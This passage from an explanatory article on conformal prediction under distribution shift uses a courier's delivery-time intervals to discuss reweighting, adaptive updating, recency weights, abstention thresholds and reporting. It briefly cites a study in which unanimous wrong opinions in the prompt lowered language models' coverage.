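| Building area, new continent | 64% | 76% | 81% |

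None of the five methods that give an interval for every input reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. In the shifted cell-count data, training images had 51 to 150 cells and test images had 1 to 200, so about half of the test images lay outside the training range. If the ensemble's intervals still contained the true count for 90% of the test images inside that range, they did so for only about a quarter of those outside it. Coverage fell each time the researchers widened the test range.

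Ensembles did best on average on the real datasets, but on the tissue images they were the worst of the five methods and the constant-width intervals were the best. The researchers couldn't explain this. The networks and images are small by current standards, so newer models may make smaller errors under these shifts, but the conformal guarantee still wouldn't apply to them.

Gustafsson and colleagues also tested methods that could abstain from predicting. The best one fitted a Gaussian mixture to the network's features for the training images, and abstained when a new image's features were less typical than those of 95% of the validation images. The table shows how this affected a single mean-and-variance network.

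| Dataset | Coverage, answering everything | Share answered | Coverage of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts outside the training range | 54% | 54% | 89% |
| Chair angles missing from the training data | 69% | 65% | 91% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| Skin lesion size | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| Cell nuclei in tissue | 59% | 91% | 60% |
| Building area | 70% | 65% | 77% |

On the artificial datasets, the method rejected roughly the right pictures and restored coverage. On the real datasets, coverage barely improved, even for heart volume, where the method rejected 29% of the pictures. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real pictures may need a better model of which inputs are typical. Alternatively, the relation between picture and outcome may have changed, as it did for the air-quality sensor, in which case no check on the inputs would find the unreliable predictions.

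Abstaining when the ensemble's networks disagreed worked less well. On the shifted cell counts, it raised coverage from 59% to 66%, with the ensemble answering for three quarters of the pictures. For heart volume, coverage fell from 80% to 76%, not much more than it varied between runs. The courier therefore can't decide which addresses to refuse from its ensemble's disagreement alone.

### Steel from an unfamiliar source

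Volkov and colleagues report how CQR's coverage changed as the test data became less like the training data. The 90% intervals were for the tensile strength of steels, the stress at which they break, in megapascals (MPa). The model was again a set of boosted trees. They withheld single records at random, then whole grades of steel, whole families of grades, and whole sources of data.

| Withheld from training | Coverage | Average width (MPa) | Typical error of point predictions (MPa) |
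|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 | 114 |
| Grades | 83.1% | 357 | 175 |
| Families | 76.1% | 385 | 218 |
| Sources | 37.6% | 412 | 277 |

On unseen sources, coverage was 52.4 points below the 90% target. The typical error was more than twice as large as on random records, but the intervals were only 9% wider. The courier's data would change in a similar way if it opened a depot in another city and used the old network there.

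The steel figures come from summary tables, so Volkov and colleagues couldn't calculate margins of error for them. The four tests also don't use exactly the same records. A simulation with known answers, using 12 groups of examples and a simple linear model, supports the pattern. Coverage was 90.6% when the test examples came from the same groups as the training data, and it averaged 54.3% when two groups chosen at random were missing from training. The standard deviation between runs was 28.5 points, so coverage was still good for some missing groups and terrible for others. A user could not have told from the intervals which case applied.

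### Deliberately altered inputs

People can also change the inputs on purpose. If customers pay by distance, one who lives 18 km away might enter an address 10 km away. The courier would quote 21 to 50 minutes, but the network's median for 18 km is about 53 minutes, so more than half of such trips would fall outside the interval.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured a loss of this kind in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The models output sets of answers calibrated to contain the right one 90% of the time. When the test added the opinions of other participants who all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen, about 72% for Llama and about 74% for Mistral. Only Gemma stayed near 90%. Each model had its own calibration, so a poorly matched threshold doesn't explain the drop.

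The conformal correction sets a threshold from the scores of unaltered inputs, and coverage on altered inputs is the share whose scores stay below it. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that an attacker who pushes every score above the threshold brings coverage to zero. The same risk applies to regression, which Jeary (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, includes among the tasks where altered inputs void the coverage guarantee.

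## Choosing a response to changed data

When new trips differ from the calibration trips, the courier's best response depends on what it knows about the difference.

| Change | What the firm knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A supermarket contract brings more trips of 15 to 20 km | The new mix of distances | Reweight the calibration scores |
| A bridge closes | Each trip's time, soon after the trip ends | Adjust the target level after each trip |
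| Traffic slowly gets heavier | Recent trips are more relevant than old ones | Give recent trips more weight |
| An order comes from 30 km away | No recorded trip is similar | Decline, collect trips there or rely on known facts about the route |

### When the new mix of inputs is known

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal prediction to cases where the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input doesn't. The method, weighted conformal prediction, gives each input x a weight w(x), the number of times as common that input is in the new data as in the old. If the supermarket contract raises the share of long trips from 20% to 60% and the mix within each group stays the same, long trips have a weight of 3 and short trips a weight of 0.5.

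For a quantile network, the procedure is:

1. Compute the usual CQR score of each calibration example.
2. Give each calibration example the share pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), where x is the new input and the sum runs over the calibration set.
3. Place the remaining share, w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), at a score of infinity.
4. Sort the scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the correction Q(x).
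5. Move both ends of the interval outward by Q(x).

The share at infinity belongs to the new trip, whose score nobody knows yet. With equal weights, the procedure is ordinary CQR.

Suppose the courier's 19 calibration trips from before, whose two largest scores are 3 and 11 minutes, each have a weight of 1. If the new trip also has a weight of 1, each share is 1/20 and the correction is 3 minutes. If the new trip has a weight of 2, the total weight is 21 and the 18 smallest scores hold only 86% of it, so the correction is 11 minutes. Above a weight of about 2.1, the share at infinity exceeds 10%, so the finite scores hold less than 90% of the weight and the interval is infinite. In general, this happens when w(x) is greater than α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration weights. With 1,000 calibration trips of weight 1, the limit is about 111.

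The weights are right because each trip's share is the probability that it is the new one, if we see all 20 trips without knowing which is new. If nothing has changed, that probability is 1/20 for every trip. If a trip's distance is three times as common among new orders as among old ones, that trip is three times as likely to be the new one as a trip of weight 1. The new trip's score is therefore at most Q(x) with probability at least 1 − α.

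The guarantee requires correct weights, and every input that can occur in the new data must also have been possible in the old. It applies to average coverage over the new mix of trips, not to coverage at each distance. For the earlier fixed-width intervals, reweighting might raise coverage from 95% to 99% for short trips and from 70% to 84% for long ones. Coverage would then average 90% over the new mix, but it would still be too low for long trips.

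The courier can estimate the weights without new delivery times. It trains a classifier to tell old orders from new ones and uses p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is the predicted probability that an order is new. This weight also depends on how many orders of each kind the training data contains, but that factor cancels in the shares.

Tibshirani and co-authors tested weighted conformal intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. They drew test examples so that some inputs became more common, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the test examples. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the exact weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers. One classifier, a random forest, sometimes output a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite,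 so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Because of that limit, an unfamiliar input can go unnoticed. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. If the courier's 1,000 calibration trips have weights near 1, the interval becomes infinite only when the new trip's weight reaches about 111. Even the address 30 km away would therefore get a finite interval, unless the courier also checks whether that distance is within the range of its data.

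### The price of reweighting

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is (Σ w)² / Σ w², with both sums over the calibration examples. If 800 of the courier's 1,000 calibration trips are short and 200 are long, the effective size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is then about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for equal weights.

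Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, asked whether a better correction could avoid this loss, assuming the weights are known exactly. In their analysis, m calibration examples have an effective size of m/(1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² is the average squared weight over the old inputs. For the courier, that average is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so the effective size is again 500.

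In one constructed case, all new inputs have the same value, and only one in 1 + χ² of the old inputs has it. Whatever rule a firm uses to choose the correction, some possible distribution of outcomes then makes the average coverage error at least a constant times √((1 + χ²)/m). With weighted conformal prediction, the error is never more than 1.5 times that square root. At a 90% target, the constant in the lower limit is only about 0.03, so the two limits are far apart. They show how the error scales with the amount of data, but not how large it is. Exact calculations are more useful here. At large effective sizes, the average error approaches 0.24 divided by the square root of the effective size, or about 1.1 percentage points for an effective size of 500 trips.

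Getting the coverage right at K separate inputs takes more data, because each input needs its own correction. In a second construction, the effective sample size per input is m/((1 + χ²)K). With 1,000 trips, an average squared weight (1 + χ²) of 2 and 25 separate distances, the effective size is 20 trips per distance.

Reweighting also doesn't fix the quantile network. In a simulation by Isaev and co-authors with 4,096 calibration examples, the errors of a small neural network's intervals kept falling as the training set grew, while those of a straight-line model levelled off because it could not fit the curved data.

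A few very large weights are a particular problem for guarantees that hold for the specific calibration set a firm has. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a few inputs have a weight of about 21 and all others about 0.99. A guarantee based on the largest weight cuts the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of about 21. Measured by the average squared weight, the effective size falls by less than a third, because the heavily weighted inputs are very rare in the old data. The paper therefore caps the weights at a chosen level and accounts for the error this introduces.

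Reweighting can't help when the bridge closes, because the mix of distances stays the same and every weight is 1.

### When outcomes arrive one at a time

The courier learns each trip's time within hours, so it can detect the effect of the bridge from its misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level used for the next interval after every outcome:

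α next = α now + γ(α − miss)

Here α is the tolerated share of misses, 0.1, and "α now" is the working level, which starts at 0.1. "Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005, so a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which means nine hits cancel one miss.

Suppose the courier has 1,000 calibration scores and uses CQR's rule to turn the working level into a rank. After the bridge closes, the first five trips might go like this:

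| Trip | Working level | Rank of the score used | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 901 | Miss | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 906 | Miss | 0.0910 |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 910 | Hit | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 910 | Miss | 0.0870 |
| 5 | 0.0870 | 914 | Hit | 0.0875 |

The intervals widen slowly. If the intervals miss half of the trips, the level falls by an average of 0.002 per trip, so it takes at least 25 trips to get from 0.1 to 0.05. With γ = 0.05 it would take about three trips, but every miss would then lower the level by 0.045, even in a month when the data had not changed.

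The method guarantees the long-run share of misses without any assumption about the data. If the working level drops below 0, the interval becomes infinite, the next outcome must be a hit, and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty, the next outcome must be a miss, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it changes by γ(α − miss) at each step, the sum of those changes is limited too. After T trips,

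|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting level. With the courier's settings the right side is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 trips and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee says little about a firm's first few months.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share price fluctuations. They report four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, the ordinary intervals failed to cover the fluctuations during the 2008 financial crisis. With adaptive updating, coverage over windows of 500 trading days stayed near 90%, varying no more than expected by chance. They also applied CQR to the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive on election night. Ordinary CQR's coverage dropped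 whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed near 90%.

When Gibbs and Candès used absolute errors as scores instead of errors relative to the forecast, coverage swung much more widely, because the typical size of the errors changed over time. The courier could likewise make its scores relative by dividing them by the width of the interval.

### What a long-run average leaves unprotected

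Average coverage over time can hide long periods of failure. If the courier's intervals cover all 900 trips on dry days and none of the 100 trips in snow, average coverage is 90%. The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for groups such as short and long trips, because hits on short trips raise the working level used for the next long trip.

The update also needs outcomes promptly. A firm that predicts the strength of concrete after a year must wait a year to learn whether today's interval contained the result, so it can't use that result to adjust tomorrow's interval. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes and outcomes that arrive in batches as open problems.

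*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the coverage error over shorter periods without requiring the firm to know the size of the shift in advance. For each new input, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives more weight to recent cases with similar inputs, computes a weighted quantile of their scores, and updates the working level as Gibbs and Candès do. The courier's long trips would then get corrections mostly from other long trips. But the method gives no weight to an infinite score, so for an address 30 km away it can only reuse the scores of shorter trips.

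*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies a version that updates the correction itself. If the correction is 3 minutes and the step is 1 minute, a miss raises the correction to 3.9 minutes and a hit lowers it to 2.9. This suits the closed bridge, because the correction can grow beyond the largest score in the old calibration set. However, a constant step keeps the correction moving even when the data are stable, so the true coverage also fluctuates.

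They prove that strict control of the average makes some of this fluctuation unavoidable. If each interval had exactly a 10% chance of missing its trip, the number of misses in 10,000 trips would average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that always keeps the count closer to 1,000 than that has to widen or narrow intervals just to make up for earlier luck.

Gui and co-authors express the strictness as a limit on the average, which must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target after T trips. For β up to ½, a method can meet the limit on any data and match ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, apart from constant factors. For β above ½, the number of trips on which its interval differs from the ideal one must grow at least as fast as T^β. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when necessary to meet the limit.

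Steps that shrink in proportion to T^(β−1) also satisfy the limit, but the resulting intervals disagree with the ideal interval more often, on the order of T^((1+β)/2) trips. With β = ½ and 10,000 trips, that is 1,000 disagreements compared with 100, ignoring constants. Shrinking steps also make the correction respond slowly to late changes. If the step is 1 minute at the first trip and shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, a miss after 10,000 trips raises the correction by only 0.009 minutes. A courier that uses shrinking steps should therefore reset the step to its starting size when it hears that a bridge has closed.

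### When the data drift slowly

If traffic gets slightly heavier every month, last week's trips are probably a better guide than last year's, even if the firm doesn't know how to describe the change. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses the weighted quantile again, with weights that depend on a trip's age instead of its distance. The new trip has a weight of 1, the most recent calibration trip has a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, where ρ is slightly below 1. The firm has to fix ρ in advance and not tune it on the calibration scores.

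The loss of coverage, compared with the target, is at most

Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration trip i. The distance dᵢ measures how much the data would change, statistically, if trip i and the new trip swapped places. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the trips are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distribution of trip i and that of the new trip.

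Suppose that this distance grows by 0.0002 for every trip further back in time. With 1,000 calibration trips, the limits are:

| ρ | Effective size | Standard deviation of coverage | Largest loss from drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1,000 | 0.95 points | 20 points |
| 0.99 | 199 | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.95 | 39 | 4.8 points | 0.8 points |

A smaller ρ protects better against drift but relies on fewer trips, a drawback that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also stresses. With a long history, the share of the weight at infinity is 1 − ρ, so a 90% interval is finite only if ρ is above 0.9. A ρ near 0.99 seems sensible for the courier.

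The firm can't calculate the bound for real data, because it doesn't know the distances. But the bound is zero when the trips are exchangeable, so fixed weights never lower average coverage below the target if nothing has changed. Estimated distance weights don't have this guarantee, because errors in them can lower coverage even without a shift. Barber and co-authors also prove a tighter bound that compares only the prediction errors. A drift in something the network ignores, such as the colour of the parcels, doesn't increase this bound if it has no effect on those errors.

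On records of electricity use in Australia, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed near the target. Sudden changes are harder to handle. With ρ = 0.99, the trips made after the bridge closes don't hold half of the weight until there are 69 of them. A firm that knows the date of the change should drop the older trips at the affected distances once it has enough new ones.

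### When the input lies outside the data

For the address 30 km away, there are no relevant scores to reweight and no recent misses to learn from. Lawal and colleagues conclude that a guarantee there has to come from outside the existing data. They name three options: declining to predict, collecting measurements in the new region, or using physical knowledge.

When the model gives no prediction, the firm needs another way to handle the case. A dispatcher could estimate the time, or the firm could quote "by the end of the day" or phone the customer to arrange a slot.

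Collecting measurements works quickly if the region is narrow. With nine trips of about 30 km, the courier can calibrate the intervals for such trips separately, using the largest of the nine scores. Suppose the network's interval is 70 to 102 minutes and the largest score comes from a trip that took 52 minutes by motorway. The score is 18, and the corrected interval is 52 to 120 minutes. Such intervals cover at least 90% of trips on average, but with only nine calibration trips, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The upper end is also probably too high, because the correction moves both ends even though the motorway trip fell below the interval. Once the firm has a few dozen of these trips, it should retrain the network on some and calibrate on the rest.

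Three trips can be enough to reveal a bad interval. If the intervals at 30 km really covered 90% of trips, two or more of the first three trips would fall outside them less than 3% of the time.

Physical knowledge can replace some measurements. In the earlier motorway example, the 90% range for 30 km was 49 to 96 minutes if the motorway stretch reliably takes 6 minutes, and 65 to 130 if drivers stay on ordinary roads. A firm that doesn't know which route its drivers will take can quote 49 to 130, which covers at least 90% of trips on either route. That coverage depends entirely on the assumptions about the roads, and a traffic jam on the motorway would make them false.

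### Setting an abstention threshold

To decline automatically, the courier needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is and a threshold above which it refuses. The score could be the variance of an ensemble's means or the distance to the nearest recorded trips. Without examples from changed conditions, the firm can set the threshold by how many familiar orders it is willing to refuse:

1. Set aside trips that played no part in training. Training trips would look too familiar and make the threshold too low.
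2. Compute the unfamiliarity score of each one.
3. Choose a tolerated refusal rate, such as 5%, and apply CQR's rank rule to these scores. With 199 trips, the threshold is the 190th smallest score.
4. Refuse any new order whose score is above the threshold.
5. Correct the intervals on those calibration trips that the firm would have answered, using trips that played no part in steps 1 to 3.

A new order that is exchangeable with the held-out trips has at most a 5% chance of being refused, by the same argument as for CQR. Step 5 matters because refusing unusual trips changes the mix of the remaining trips, and the coverage guarantee should apply to the trips that get an interval.

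Suppose the 190th score is an ensemble variance of 2.1. With that threshold, the courier gives an interval for its 10 km trip, which has a variance of 0.4, but not for its 30 km trip, which has a variance of 74.8. The threshold only controls how often the courier refuses familiar orders, so the courier should also refuse to give an interval for any trip over 20 km.

If the firm has some labelled trips from changed conditions, it can use them to choose the threshold. It sorts the trips by unfamiliarity, computes the coverage of all trips below each possible threshold, and takes the highest threshold at which coverage is still 90%. It should then measure coverage again on other trips, because coverage on the trips used to choose the threshold will be slightly too high. If coverage is no better among familiar trips than among unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliarity score is no use for setting a threshold.

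### What to report

Coverage on the answered orders can look good simply because the firm refuses most of them. The firm should report it with the refusal rate and the number of answered orders, both overall and by group. Suppose the courier refuses orders by ensemble disagreement alone and gets these results for 1,000 orders:

| Distance | Orders | Refused | Answered | Inside the interval | Coverage of the answered |
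|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 km | 400 | 8 | 392 | 363 | 93% |
| 15 to 20 km | 500 | 50 | 450 | 396 | 88% |
| Over 20 km | 100 | 92 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 764 | 90% |

The overall coverage is on target, although the few intervals given for deliveries beyond 20 km are unreliable. Only 76% of all customers received an interval that contained their delivery time. The firm should also record delivery times for the orders where it withheld an interval. If the withheld intervals would have covered 90% of those times, the threshold is too strict.

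An unexpectedly high refusal rate is a warning sign. If the courier expects to refuse 5% of orders but refuses 12% of the 400 orders in a month, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Lawal and co-authors recommend also reporting the effective size of the calibration set, because weighted CQR refuses many orders when that size is small.

### A deployment routine

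The routine starts with the split of the data, because a bad split makes every later check look better than it should.

1. **Decide what will be new in use.** For the courier this may be drivers, depots or months, and for a factory it may be machines. Keep each driver, machine or site whole when dividing the data into training, validation, calibration and test sets. In the jet-engine data, splitting engines between training and calibration cost up to 12 percentage points of coverage in the worst group.
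2. **Put time in order.** If the model will run next winter, calibrate on the latest period available and test on the one after it. Include a past winter if there is one.
3. **Count the units as well as the rows.** A thousand calibration trips by three drivers say little about a fourth. For an exact guarantee for a new driver, the courier can pick one random trip from each calibration driver, so that the drivers are the exchangeable units. It then needs at least nine calibration drivers for a finite 90% interval. Pooling all the trips gives steadier intervals without that guarantee.
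4. **Train, correct and test.** Record coverage, average width and typical error for each group.
5. **Check each new input.** Refuse it, or send it to a person, if it is outside the recorded range or above the unfamiliarity threshold.
6. **Check the mix of inputs regularly.** Train a classifier to tell recent orders from calibration orders. If it does better than guessing on held-out orders, compute the weights and the effective size. Use weighted CQR if the size is in the hundreds, and collect more trips if it is only a few tens.
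7. **Record every outcome.** Use adaptive updating if outcomes arrive promptly, and recency weights if they arrive late or in batches. Watch the misses by group and by side, since the overall average can stay at 90% while one depot's customers wait for late parcels.
8. **Set a limit for retraining in advance.** With 90% coverage, the number of misses in 100 independent trips has a standard deviation of 3, so 20 misses are strong evidence of a change. Retrain on recent data, then calibrate again on drivers or weeks that the new network has not trained on.
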